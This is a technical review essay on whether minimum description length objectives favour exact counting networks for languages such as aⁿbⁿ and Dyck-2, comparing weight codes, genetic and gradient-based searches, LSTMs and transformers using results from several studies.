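If a network gives probability q to the next symbol, a suitable code can transmit that symbol in about log₂(1/q) bits. Summing this over every symbol in the sample gives |D:H|, the cross-entropy in bits before averaging over symbols. As Abudy and colleagues point out, minimising description length therefore means minimising the usual loss plus a penalty, |H|. Both terms are in bits, so there is no coefficient λ to choose. |D:H| grows with the sample and |H| does not, so a larger sample can justify a larger network.

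To measure |H|, one needs a code for weights. Lan and colleagues (2024) write each weight as a fraction and spend one bit on the sign. A whole number with k binary digits becomes k ones, a zero and then the digits themselves, 2k + 1 bits in all. The ones tell the receiver how many digits to expect. The number 5, for example, is 101 in binary and becomes 1110101. (Their printed formula has one fewer 1 for powers of 2, but their worked example follows the rule given here.)

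| Weight | Fraction | Sign | Numerator | Denominator | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 2/5 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 13 |
| 127 | 127/1 | 1 | 15 | 3 | 19 |
| 0.02234 | 1117/50,000 | 1 | 23 | 33 | 57 |

The last weight has the smallest L1 and L2 penalties of the four but the longest code. Encoding the weight 128 would take 21 bits, two more than encoding 127.

Under this code, storing a text in the digits of a single weight also takes many bits. A weight with N binary digits after the point has a denominator of 2ᴺ, so the fraction takes about 4N bits. Memorising a passage this way shortens the total description only if the training data repeat it several times.

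### Networks evolved from random starts

Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, used this score to train free-form networks. Here |H| also covers the number of units, the connections and the activation functions. A linear unit adds no extra bits, a ReLU or sigmoid adds 4, and a step function, which outputs 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, adds 8.

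The score jumps when a weight changes slightly, because encoding 1 takes 7 bits and encoding 0.999 takes 43. Gradient descent needs a score that changes smoothly, so Lan and Geyer's team used a genetic algorithm. It maintained 125,000 networks in 250 separate populations. At each step it drew two networks from a population, copied the one with the lower score, made a random change to the copy and replaced the other network with it. The change could add or remove a unit or connection, alter a weight or replace an activation function. Each run started from random networks without hidden units and lasted 25,000 generations.

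Given 500 strings with n between 1 and 22, the search found a network for aⁿbⁿ with one hidden unit, four connections and three biases. The hidden unit is a ReLU counter with a recurrent weight of exactly 1. A bias lowers it by 1 at every step and each a adds 2, so it rises by 1 on an a and falls by 1 on a b. The network sets negative outputs to 0 and divides the others by their sum, instead of using a softmax.

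| Read | Counter | Output for a | Output for b | Output for # |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| # (start) | 0 | 7/3 | 0 | 0.0000003 |
| the kth a | k | 7/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 |
| the kth b, with k < n | n − k | −2/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 |
| the nth b | 0 | −2/3 | 0 | 0.0000003 |

During the a's, the outputs 7/3 and 1 become probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. After the last b, only the end symbol has a positive output, so it receives probability 1 even though its output is tiny. These four rows cover every step of every string, so checking them proves that the network's probabilities are correct for all n to within 10⁻⁶. The seven weights and biases take 65 bits to encode. Abudy and colleagues later reported 139 bits for the whole network.

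The search also reached 100% deterministic accuracy on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, aⁿb²ⁿ and aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ. Lan and colleagues (2021) give a proof for each, but some proofs are weaker than others. For aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ, some probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.2. For Dyck-1, they prove only that the network gives probability 0 to a closing bracket when the string is balanced and to the end symbol when it is not. The probability of another opening bracket should stay at 0.3, but in this network it falls as the number of open brackets grows. On aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ, the best network reached 99.9%.

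The comparison networks were Elman networks, GRUs and LSTMs, trained by gradient descent in 84 configurations with three random seeds each. The best of these on aⁿbⁿ scored 99.8%, no more than a network that always predicts b.

The more informative comparison changes only the objective and keeps the same search, settings and activation functions. None of these runs was given an exact network. Without a penalty, the search produced a network with 126 hidden units and 299 connections. With L1 or L2, it found networks with 6 hidden units and 23 or 33 connections. The L1 network had a test loss of 0.553 bits per symbol, compared with an optimum of 0.258. The unpenalized and L2 networks had infinite test loss because they gave probability 0 to symbols that occurred. With description length as the objective, the search found a network with one hidden unit and the optimal test loss.

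Lan and colleagues chose the best of three runs by test performance, which makes the results in their main table look a little cleaner than they are. When they chose by training score instead, accuracy on aⁿbⁿcⁿ with 500 strings dropped from 100% to 97.6%. On that sample, therefore, an inexact network had a description length at least as short as the exact one's. They acknowledge that description length is "not immune to overfitting" and suggest that an unlucky sample may be the cause.

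### The hand-built LSTM against the trained one

In 2024 Lan and colleagues applied the same weight code to the two LSTMs they had compared under L1 and L2. On the slice around the hand-built network, the lowest description length was 3,920, at the network itself. The lowest values were 5,880 around the trained network, which fails at n = 73, and 5,870 around the one trained without early stopping. Of the objectives they compared, only description length had its lowest score at a network with perfect accuracy.

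The two networks' cross-entropies are almost identical, so nearly all of the difference of 1,960 comes from the weights. Gradient descent produces weights with many digits. Before computing |H|, Lan and colleagues rounded each weight to the closest fraction with a denominator of at most 1,000. A weight of 1.234 then becomes 617/500 and takes 41 bits, whereas 5/4 would take 15. If three quarters of the trained network's hundred or so weights could be rounded this coarsely without raising the training loss, the gap would close. Lan and colleagues do not report the effect of coarser rounding. Their results show that the exact network beats this trained network at this precision, but not that it beats every network that miscounts.

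The slice around the hand-built network adds little evidence, because all the other grid points turn weights such as 127 into long fractions, which adds hundreds of bits to |H|. A network whose weights were short fractions would be the lowest point on its own slice whether or not it could count.

### Six languages from an exact start

Abudy and colleagues tested the objective on six languages, with 500 training strings for aⁿbⁿ. Besides aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Dyck-1, they used

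- Dyck-2, which has two kinds of bracket and needs a stack to remember which kind to close next,
- nested sums of 1s, such as ((1+1)+(1+1)), and
- Toy-English, with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep".

The genetic algorithm's starting population included an exact network for each language. In Experiment 1, the search could change both the architecture and the weights. The table shows the exact network beside the one the search selected by description length.

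| Language | Exact: network bits | Exact: network + data | Selected: network bits | Selected: network + data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 1,671 | 139 | 1,668 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 1,725 | 241 | 1,725 |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 1,657 | 113 | 1,657 |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 2,701 | 327 | 2,457 |
| Nested sums | 967 | 3,548 | 431 | 3,012 |
| Toy-English | 870 | 3,103 | 414 | 2,646 |

In Experiment 2, the population consisted only of copies of the exact network, and the search could change only weights and biases. The next table shows the test loss of the selected networks as a percentage above the theoretical optimum. Results for Experiment 1 are before the slash, and those for Experiment 2 are after it. An asterisk marks a loss that was infinite until Abudy and colleagues replaced probabilities of 0 with 10⁻¹⁰.

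| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.2* / 0.2 | 11.4* / 0.1 | 13.0* / 0.2 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 3.2* / 0.0 | 0.6 / 0.1 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 7.5* / 1.1 | 10.7* / 1.2 | 15.1* / 1.3 |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0 / 0.0 | 16.1* / 2.8* | 21.3* / 11.2* | 12.5* / 19.5* |
| Nested sums | −0.4 / 0.1 | 1.0* / 0.4* | 1.4* / 5.1* | 7.0* / 21.3* |
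| Toy-English | 2.0* / 0.8 | 12.6* / 12.7* | 21.0* / 39.3* | 39.4* / 38.4* |

(The −0.4 does not mean that a network beat the true grammar. The test set covers only expressions of up to 40 symbols, and a network can do better than the grammar on part of the distribution.)

On aⁿbⁿ, the search without a penalty found a network that encodes the data in about 44 fewer bits than the exact network but is itself 291 bits larger (430 rather than 139). Plain cross-entropy favors this larger network because it ignores network size, even though the total description length is 247 bits longer.

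Under L1 and L2, the exact network for aⁿbⁿ has a higher objective than the selected network, whatever the penalty weight λ. The network selected with L1 fits the sample better than the exact one (1,498 bits against 1,532) and has a smaller penalty (5.46 against 7.00). The same holds for L2, and for both penalties on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the nested sums and Toy-English. On the two bracket languages, the exact network has the smaller penalty, so a larger λ might have given it the lower objective.

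The L1 network's test loss on aⁿbⁿ is only 0.2% above the optimum, but the asterisk indicates that the network gives probability 0 to some symbol that occurs. With the replacement value for zero probabilities, each such symbol contributes 33 bits to the loss. The average is so low that the affected strings must be very rare, with n of about 25 or more. The network therefore fails on strings not much longer than those in training, but these failures barely raise the test loss because it weights strings by their probability.

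When only the weights could change, description length lost nearly all of its advantage on the counting languages. L2 matched it on aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ to the precision that Abudy and colleagues reported, although the L2 networks had longer codes. The two objectives differed clearly on Dyck-2, the nested sums and Toy-English, and less on Dyck-1.

### The selected network is not quite exact

Even on aⁿbⁿ, the search under description length selected a network that differs slightly from the exact solution. It has the same length as the exact network, 139 bits, but encodes the data in 2.4 fewer bits. A change to one output explains both figures. In the exact network, this output is 7/3, which sets the odds of another a against the first b. The sample contains 1,289 cases of another a and 500 of the first b, so odds near 2.58 would fit it best. The table compares some fractions that could replace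 7/3, with the other 126 bits of the network unchanged.

| Odds | Probability of another a | Bits for the odds | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 9 | 1,546.5 | 1,681.5 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 9 | 1,535.0 | 1,670.0 |
| 7/3 (exact) | 0.700 | 13 | 1,531.8 | 1,670.8 |
| 5/2 | 0.714 | 13 | 1,529.4 | 1,668.4 |
| 13/5 | 0.722 | 17 | 1,529.2 | 1,672.2 |

The reported length of the encoded data, 1,529.39 bits, matches the result of using 5/2. Abudy also lists the same L1 and L2 sums for both networks. This is consistent with a change in a single bias, because the sums seem to exclude biases. The exact network ranks only third in this table.

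But the counter is the same in all five versions. Description length limits how closely a network can fit chance features of the sample. For example, 13/5 would fit slightly better than 5/2, but it takes 4 more bits to encode and shortens the encoding of the data by only 0.2 bits. On a large enough sample, 7/3 would give the shortest total description. In explaining why trained networks stop counting, a stopping probability that is off by 0.014 matters much less than a leak in the counter.

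### The dependence on the code

The fraction code was a choice, and another code could rank the networks differently. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) treats any assignment of lengths ℓ to predictors as a description language if the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all predictors is at most 1. At most 2ᵏ predictors can therefore have a length of k bits or less. This limits how many networks can have short codes, but not which ones, so someone who already knew the answer could give the exact network for aⁿbⁿ a one-bit code.

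A simpler alternative is to store every weight with the same number of bits, which makes |H| proportional to the number of weights. The hand-built and trained LSTMs have the same number of weights, so their |H| would be equal, and the comparison would depend only on cross-entropy, which is nearly the same for both.

Lan and colleagues (2024) defend the fraction code by saying that it follows an intuitive notion of simplicity. The code does suit networks with a linear or ReLU counter, since they need a recurrent weight of 1 and no nonzero weight has a shorter encoding. A leaky counter with a weight of 0.999 takes 36 more bits to encode and counts less accurately.

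An LSTM instead needs a large input to its forget gate, and larger numbers cost more. Take the hand-built LSTM with 31 in place of 127, which is 64 bits shorter. Now lower only the bias that controls the forget gate of the counting cell:

| Forget-gate bias | Cost in bits | First error |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 15 | none from the gate |
| 15 | 13 | near n = 1,400 |
| 7 | 11 | n = 26 |

The last column comes from the error formula for a leaking count and the hand-built output layer. When no training string is longer than n = 21, a bias of 7 adds less than a tenth of a bit to the description of the data and removes 4 bits from the description of the network, so the LSTM with this bias has a shorter total description than the exact one, even though it fails at n = 26. With several thousand more strings, raising the bias from 7 to 15 would shorten the total. No sample would justify raising it from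 15 to 31, since strings with n above 1,400 have a total probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷.

For this LSTM design and this code, the exact network does not minimize description length either. Lan and colleagues (2024) allowed that an imperfect network could conceivably score better, but they considered this unlikely with a reasonable code. The pull away from saturation is much weaker than under L1 or L2, and on a larger sample it stops at a network that still counts correctly into the thousands of symbols. But it has the same cause, which is that the last bits of precision improve the fit to the data too little to offset the penalty they add.

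A more basic problem is that |H| may not be the complexity of a solution, because the fraction code measures only one way of writing the solution down, and a shorter way may exist. The hand-built LSTMs with 31 and with 127 give the same predictions on every string of practical length, yet their description lengths differ by 64 bits. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) notes that classical treatments of description length assume a one-to-one relation between parameters and distributions, which neural networks lack.

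### When the sample is too small to pay for the rule

Dyck-2 is the clearest case of a wrong network with a better score. The network that the search selected in Experiment 1 is 252 bits shorter than the exact one and fits the training strings only 9 bits worse, for a total of 2,457 bits against 2,701. On the test set, it is 2.0% worse than the optimum. The exact network was in the starting population but scored worse on the objective, so a better search would not have selected it.

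A defender can reply that the principle should work this way, because a learner has no grounds to assume a stack unless it saves more bits in encoding the data than it adds to the network. More data should then reverse the ranking. In Experiment 2, the search found a shorter version of the exact network, with 490 bits and the same fit. It is 163 bits longer than the wrong network but saves about 0.046 bits per string by the test loss, or 0.018 by the training loss, so the ranking would reverse somewhere between 3,500 and 9,300 strings.

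The 2021 study supports the same conclusion. For Dyck-2, Lan and colleagues used 20,000 strings, a number they chose so that a larger network's better fit could make up for its longer description. Their hand-built stack network scored 147,804 bits, and the search's best network scored 148,497. The objective therefore favoured the exact network on that sample, but the search failed to find it. They concluded that the search was at fault, and they were right given these scores.

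For aⁿbⁿ, a rough counter needs much less data to offset the bits used to describe it. It saves about 2 bits on an average string, so even a counter that took 100 bits to describe would save that many within about 50 strings. This helps explain why the 2021 search found the correct counter from only 100 strings, although its test loss was still above the optimum (0.294 bits per symbol against 0.258).

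Toy-English shows another risk of small samples. The network selected in Experiment 1 has a shorter description than the exact network and fits the training data slightly better, but it gives probability 0 to a symbol that can occur, so its true test loss is infinite. If each zero counts as 33 bits, the reported gap of 2.0% means that such errors affect at most about one string in 400. Abudy and colleagues argue that the approximations in some of their selected networks preserve the underlying rule, as when a softmax output only comes close to 0. Giving probability 0 to a symbol the grammar allows is the opposite error, because it excludes correct sentences.

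### What an exact starting point can test

Abudy and colleagues started the search for each objective from the same exact network and made available the activation functions that exact networks use. This let them compare objectives without requiring the search to discover a solution, and without differences in starting point biasing the comparison. If a search leaves the exact network for one with a lower score, that objective does not rank the exact network first. If the search stays, the result is less conclusive, because the exact network may be the optimum or the search may have missed something better.

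The exact networks used as starting points for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Dyck-1 came from earlier searches that minimized description length, so it is unsurprising that a further search with the same objective kept them or changed them only slightly. Each condition also had a single random seed, as in the gradient-descent runs. The 2021 runs from random starts are better evidence that the objective can lead a search to an exact counter.

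### Objectives with a slope

In practice, |H| is hard to use as a training objective because gradient descent cannot minimize it directly. When Abudy and colleagues started gradient descent from exact weights for aⁿbⁿ without a penalty, the code for the weights grew from 274 to 5,524 bits, while the code for the data shrank by about 3 bits. Their genetic search used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours per network. They propose developing faster hardware and software for such searches, and differentiable substitutes for |H| that still favor simple networks.

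*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) develops description-length objectives for transformers but describes a remaining gap between the theory and the objectives used in practice.

Prequential coding does not require a code for the weights. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains that the sender and receiver train identical networks as the data arrive, so neither has to transmit the network. Each new item takes as many bits as the network's loss on it before training on that item. The total depends on the learning algorithm and includes no separate penalty for complexity.

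*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) connects the two approaches by proving that the prequential regret, roughly the extra bits used while learning, is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters. That length is relative to the distribution of parameters that the training algorithm tends to produce, so weights that gradient descent almost never reaches, such as those of the hand-built LSTM, have a very long description. A prequential score can compare learning algorithms on aⁿbⁿ, but it would not give the exact LSTM the advantage that the fraction code does.

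## How much of the failure belongs to the search

Training can miss the exact network either because the search fails to find it, even though it scores best on the objective, or because another network scores better and the search correctly finds that one. Both failures produce a network that isn't exact, so it is hard to tell them apart from the result alone.

### Four combinations

| | The search gets to the lowest value, or near it | The search stops well short of it |
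|---|---|---|
| The exact network ranks first | Training finds the exact network. Example: evolution under description length on aⁿbⁿ in 2021 | The search is at fault. Example: the same method on Dyck-2 with 20,000 strings |
| Another network ranks first | The objective is at fault. Examples: evolution without a penalty on aⁿbⁿ; description length on Dyck-2 with 500 strings | The result depends on where the search stops. Example: the LSTM that fails at n = 73 |

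The bottom-right combination can still produce a good network, because a search that stops early may stop close to the exact one, by luck or because of the route it takes. In Lan and colleagues' experiments, the LSTM whose training stopped early was more accurate than the one trained longer, to a slightly lower loss.

Comparing the objective's value at the trained network and at a hand-built one, to see which is lower, can help show whether the search or the objective is at fault. For plain cross-entropy on aⁿbⁿ, this test is inconclusive because both networks score 0.358. With values this close, the path the search takes can determine which solution it finds.

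The squared-error loss that Suzgun and colleagues used for their bracket counters also doesn't account for how likely each next symbol is, since its targets only list the symbols that could come next.

### A description length with a slope

Gradient descent cannot minimise the fraction code for weights because that code has no slope to follow. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Peter Shaw and three colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research constructed a description length that has a slope and applied it to the transformer, a network that processes all positions of a string in parallel, layer by layer.

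In this code, the sender transmits each weight approximately, as a bell curve around a mean. Sender and receiver share a second distribution, the prior, which describes typical weights. A weight takes no bits to send if its bell curve matches the prior, and it takes more bits the more precisely it must be specified. The prior is a mixture of several bell curves, and training adjusts it together with the weights. If the weights cluster at a few values, the prior can have a narrow peak at each value, and sending a weight then takes only the bits needed to identify its peak.

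This design partly answers the objection that any code for weights is arbitrary. Shaw and colleagues proved that, in the limit of ever larger transformers, a code of this kind is as good as the best possible one up to a constant that does not depend on the data. The best possible code assigns each function the length of the shortest program that computes it (its Kolmogorov complexity). On a small sample the constant may outweigh everything else, so the theorem can't be used to predict how the code would rank two counters on 500 strings.

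One test of the objective used parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The training set had 100,000 strings of 1 to 20 symbols, and the test strings had 21 to 40. For comparison, a compiler translated a program for parity into transformer weights. The compiled network moves through the string one position per layer and flips a stored bit at every 1. This requires at least one layer per symbol, so the transformers had 42 layers.

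| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not counted | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The hand-set network has by far the lower total, so the search is at fault here. About half of the training strings have an odd number of 1s, so a sender could transmit all the labels without any useful network for about 100,000 bits. Training from random weights ended with a total 28 times as large. It had barely begun to minimise the objective, so the gain from 56.4% to 60.4% is weak evidence about the objective itself. With plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the weights took 2.44 million bits and the labels 158,000, and accuracy on longer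 strings was 49.6%, no better than chance.

To find the cause, Shaw and colleagues studied a much smaller network that copies four binary inputs to four outputs through 16 hidden units. In their hand-set version, 120 of the 148 weights and biases are 0, 20 are −10 and 8 are 20. A prior with a narrow peak at each of these values can encode a 0 in about 0.3 bits. In the trained network, the prior had collapsed into one broad peak. Encoding a weight then means locating it within that peak, which takes 6 or 7 bits if the weight has to be right to a hundredth of the peak's width. The best of five runs from random weights ended at a total of 337 bits, compared with 99 for the hand-set network.

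The collapse is easy to understand because random starting weights usually come from a single bell curve, so at first a single bell curve describes them best. A prior of that shape doesn't draw the weights towards several distinct values. But Shaw and colleagues call the collapse only a potential cause of the failure. The trained version's objective value was 3.4 times the hand-set version's in the small network and about 3,200 times in the transformer, so something else probably went wrong in the transformer as well.

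Parity is also a harder test for a search than counting. Changing any single symbol changes the answer, so a solution that overlooks one symbol does no better than guessing. On aⁿbⁿ, a rough counter already gains most of the 2 bits per string available from counting, and gradient descent finds rough counters easily. The same objective might therefore work much better on aⁿbⁿ.

### Why exact counters are hard to reach

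In a linear cell, an input read k steps ago contributes Uᵏ times its original value. Over 1,000 steps, this factor is about 0.00004 for U = 0.99 and 21,000 for U = 1.01, and the gradients shrink or grow with it. Bengio and Frasconi, in *Credit Assignment through Time*, analysed this kind of difficulty with long intervals and compared alternatives to backpropagation, the usual way of computing the gradients.

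Over 50 steps, however, the two factors are only 0.61 and 1.64. Gradients neither vanish nor explode at the usual training lengths, and problems begin with the longer strings that could correct the count. Suppose the loss on a string is the square of the leftover count. For U = 1 − δ, that count is about n²δ, so the loss is about n⁴δ² and its slope is about 2n⁴δ. A gradient step of size η then multiplies δ by about 1 − 2ηn⁴. The error shrinks only if η is below about 1/n⁴, which is 0.0001 for n = 10 and 0.00000001 for n = 100. The longer string therefore needs a step size 10,000 times smaller, and the rest of the network has to learn at the same slow pace.

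*Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Fanthomme and Monasson, 2020) describes a related instability in networks trained to keep a running sum in which every input fades by a factor γ at each step. If γ is too close to 1, the network may temporarily amplify old inputs. Outputs and gradients then become large, and training can overcorrect and diverge, especially on long sequences. The single-cell ReLU networks that El-Naggar and colleagues trained in 2022 may have had a similar problem, since their validation loss fluctuated strongly throughout training without a clear trend.

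An LSTM's forget gate cannot exceed 1, so its memory cannot amplify old values in this way. The gate can only approach 1, and it does so more and more slowly. For a large input x, the slope of the gate's sigmoid is about e⁻ˣ. If the rest of the gradient stays constant, x grows with the logarithm of training time, and each further unit of x takes 2.7 times as long as the one before. A gate that reaches x = 5 after one round of training would need about 220,000 rounds to reach x = 17.3, where its value rounds to 1. Doubling the length up to which the count stays accurate takes about four times as much training.

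Adam should largely remove the obstacle of small slopes, because it divides each step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. With a learning rate of 0.01 and gradients that always pointed the same way, about 1,700 updates would saturate a gate. El-Naggar and colleagues trained their LSTMs with Adam at this learning rate, one string at a time, for 30 rounds over 10,000 strings. After those 300,000 updates, they still found few saturated gates, so small slopes cannot be the whole explanation. More likely, the gradients from different strings pointed in different directions. A leak can offset unequal steps up and down at one string length, and closing it then makes the count worse at that length, though better at others.

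Weight growth during training would help an LSTM. If every gate input already has the right sign, multiplying all the weights by a large number drives the gates to 0 or 1 and makes all the steps exactly 1. Cross-entropy encourages some growth, because wherever the next symbol is certain, larger output weights bring its probability closer to 1. But the remaining loss there shrinks exponentially with the size of the output, so this growth slows, as saturation does. The growth also affects the output weights first and helps the gates only indirectly. In a linear or ReLU counter, growth in the recurrent weight would ruin the count, since that weight has to stay at 1.

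### Other searches

If the objective scores the exact solution and close approximations almost equally, a different search might do much better on the same strings. This happened in at least one case. When Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues replaced gradient descent with a Kalman filter, LSTMs trained on aⁿbⁿcⁿ with n up to 10 worked up to n = 434 on average instead of 28. If the error in the count grows with n², working up to an n 15.5 times as large requires a leak about 240 times smaller.

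This result counts against the last step of Lan and colleagues' argument, that a stronger optimiser would not help. It fits an objective that scores many networks equally, so that the optimiser determines which one training finds. But an average reach of 434 is still not exact counting.

Mali, Ororbia and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Backpropagation Alternatives when Learning to Dynamically Count with Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared several learning algorithms on Dyck languages, with a focus on longer strings. One of their networks was an LSTM with second-order connections, whose weights act on products of inputs and hidden values. They trained it with sparse attentive backtracking, which sends error signals back only to selected earlier steps, and report that it performed stably across Dyck languages and "successfully emulates real-time-counter machines". Both the cell and the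 training algorithm differ from the standard ones, so this success cannot be attributed to the search alone. They also found that recurrent networks without an external memory could not recognise Dyck-2, which they attributed to the architecture.

### Counters built into the network

Another option is to build part of the solution into the network, so that the search has less to find. In *What Really Counts*, El-Naggar (2024) designed a counter module that holds a whole number and receives two inputs, one for adding and one for subtracting. If the larger input exceeds a threshold, the count rises or falls by exactly 1, but it never goes below 0. A second number records attempts to subtract from an empty counter, so the module can distinguish sequences that contain such attempts from those that don't, which a single ReLU cell cannot do.

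Whole-number steps have no slope, so El-Naggar assigned artificial gradients to the module. The count has a slope of 1 with respect to the adding input. Its slope with respect to the subtracting input is −1 if the count is above 0 and 0 otherwise. The slope from one count to the next is 1, except after an attempt to subtract from 0. Error signals can therefore travel back through any number of steps without vanishing or exploding, as long as no such attempt occurs.

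She tried the module both as a recurrent layer on its own and alongside a standard recurrent network, and reports better performance on Dyck-1 than with standard networks. The network still has to learn which symbol should add and which should subtract. Once it has, the count is exact at every length, because the thresholds remove small errors in the inputs. The module cannot implement a leaky counter, although a standard recurrent network beside it still could. The design does not make the objective favour exact counters over leaky ones.

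Earlier attempts that El-Naggar reviews kept the module smooth during training and replaced it with a discrete one afterwards. This improved generalisation but did not make it perfect.

Fixing one parameter can improve accuracy on longer strings. El-Naggar's linear cells, trained on strings of 8 brackets, classified 92.7% of 50-bracket strings correctly in the two-class task when their bias was fixed at 0, the correct value, and 87.9% when they learned it. In the three-class task, the figures were 85.7% and 76.5%. But when the training strings had only 2 brackets, the cells that learned their bias did slightly better.

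### When the loss measures the count

Gradient descent finds exact solutions in one setting close to counting. Fanthomme and Monasson trained networks to output the decaying running sum itself, with squared error as the loss. In the linear case, a network's response to an input q steps back is a sum of terms gλ^q, one for each nonzero eigenvalue λ of its recurrent weight matrix. The target response is sγ^q, where s is a fixed scale. If the matrix has r nonzero eigenvalues and the two responses agree for q = 1 to r + 1, all the terms with λ different from γ must cancel, so the network is correct for sequences of any length.

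When the weights start at 0, gradient descent keeps the rank of the matrix at 2 or below, so training on sequences of three steps is enough. In simulations, a small random start led to the same result, and so did Adam. Convergence is usually exponential, so each further digit of precision takes about the same time, whereas with a saturating gate each digit takes longer than the last.

These networks are leaky by design, with γ below 1. The same algebra holds for γ = 1, which gives a true counter, and only the stability of training is uncertain. Gradient descent can therefore tune a recurrent weight very precisely when every error in the running sum raises the loss. On aⁿbⁿ, however, the network receives only symbols, and a small error in the count hardly affects the loss.

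### Whether gradient descent already prefers simple networks

Gradient descent may favour networks that stay correct on longer strings, even when many other networks fit the training strings equally well. Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and colleagues (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation*, proved a result of this kind for linear recurrent networks. The correct output in their task is a fixed multiple of the latest input, so the network has to ignore all earlier inputs. They assumed unlimited training data, but only for sequences of a single length k.

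If k is larger than the number d of hidden values, every network with zero loss is correct at all lengths. If k is between 2 and d, some networks with zero loss are wrong at some lengths. For example, a network can pass each input around a ring of d positions, so that the input returns to the output d steps later, after the training sequences have ended.

Gradient descent avoids such networks if k is above 2 and the weights start out symmetric, meaning that the matrix of recurrent weights, A, equals its own transpose and the output weights are the same as the column of input weights, B. Gradient descent preserves this symmetry at every step. Zero loss requires, among other things, that BᵀA²B = 0. Because A is symmetric, BᵀA²B is the squared length of AB, so AB = 0 and an input has no effect on any later output.

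The same reasoning applies to a linear counter, whose target is the sum of all inputs so far. Zero loss on sequences of three or more steps requires BᵀB, BᵀAB and BᵀA²B to all equal 1. The squared length of AB − B is then 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, so AB = B. The network therefore keeps every input unchanged permanently, so its count is exact.

Both arguments rely mainly on the symmetry, since any search that preserved it and reached zero loss would end in the same place. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues also observed correct extrapolation from ordinary, non-symmetric starting weights, which their theorem does not cover. But both arguments need a loss that is zero only if the outputs are exactly right at the training lengths, and a classifier or next-symbol predictor can give the right output even when its count is slightly wrong. For example, El-Naggar's single linear cells classified every training string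 of 8 brackets correctly without meeting the conditions for exact counting, even though the recurrent weight of such a cell is a 1-by-1 matrix and therefore always symmetric.

Abudy and colleagues cite this theorem and *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that gradient descent is biased towards generalisation. They reply that gradient descent's successes may simply come from imperfect optimisation. They argue that fully minimising cross-entropy would produce a fully overfitted network, and that minimising the wrong objective only partially "cannot make it right".

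The reply is correct about the objective, because no search can change how an objective ranks networks. But the search can affect which network training returns. When several counters have the same loss at the training lengths, a search can prefer the exact one without increasing the loss, and further training need not undo that choice. The reply is stronger when a weight penalty pulls a gate out of saturation, because further training then moves the network away from an exact count.

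The distinction also limits Abudy and colleagues' claim that their own objective, description length, selects perfect solutions over approximations "independently of the optimization algorithm". They minimised it only with a genetic algorithm. The objective ranks solutions the same way for every search, but whether the top-ranked solution is found depends on the search. The 2.8 million bits on parity are an example.

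## Whether the diagnosis holds for transformers

Almost all the evidence on aⁿbⁿ comes from recurrent networks, and Lan et al. and Abudy et al. compared objectives only on these. Transformers usually train on cross-entropy too, often with a weight penalty, so there is reason to expect the same result, but neither group tested this. A transformer has no memory cell that could leak. It attends to the whole preceding string at every step, and its count goes wrong in a different way.

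### Counting by averaging

Every position in a transformer holds a list of numbers. In an attention layer, each position takes a weighted average of the lists at all positions up to and including its own. The weights come from a softmax over scores that compare the current position with each of these positions. If all the scores are equal, the result is a plain average.

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, used a plain average to build a transformer for Dyck-1 by hand. An opening bracket contributes +1 and a closing one −1, so after i symbols the average is the number of open brackets divided by i. A ReLU then shows whether this value is above 0. For aⁿbⁿ, let an a contribute +1, a b −1 and the start marker 0. The string aabb then gives:

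| Read | a's minus b's | Symbols so far | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| # | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| a | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| b | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| b | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The average is 0 exactly when the counts match. To recognise Dyck-1 among all possible strings, a transformer must also check every earlier position for surplus closing brackets, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains. A next-symbol predictor does not need this check.

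Dividing by the length shrinks the decisive difference as the string grows. When one b remains, the network has read 2n symbols and the average is 1/(2n).

| n | Average with one b to come | Average after the last b | Output weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0 | 184 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0 | 18,400 |

The last column gives the weight that turns the difference into a probability of 0.99 for the right symbol in both cases, if the threshold lies halfway between the two averages. In the hand-built LSTM, the corresponding values are 0.762 and 0 at every n, so one set of weights works for all lengths.

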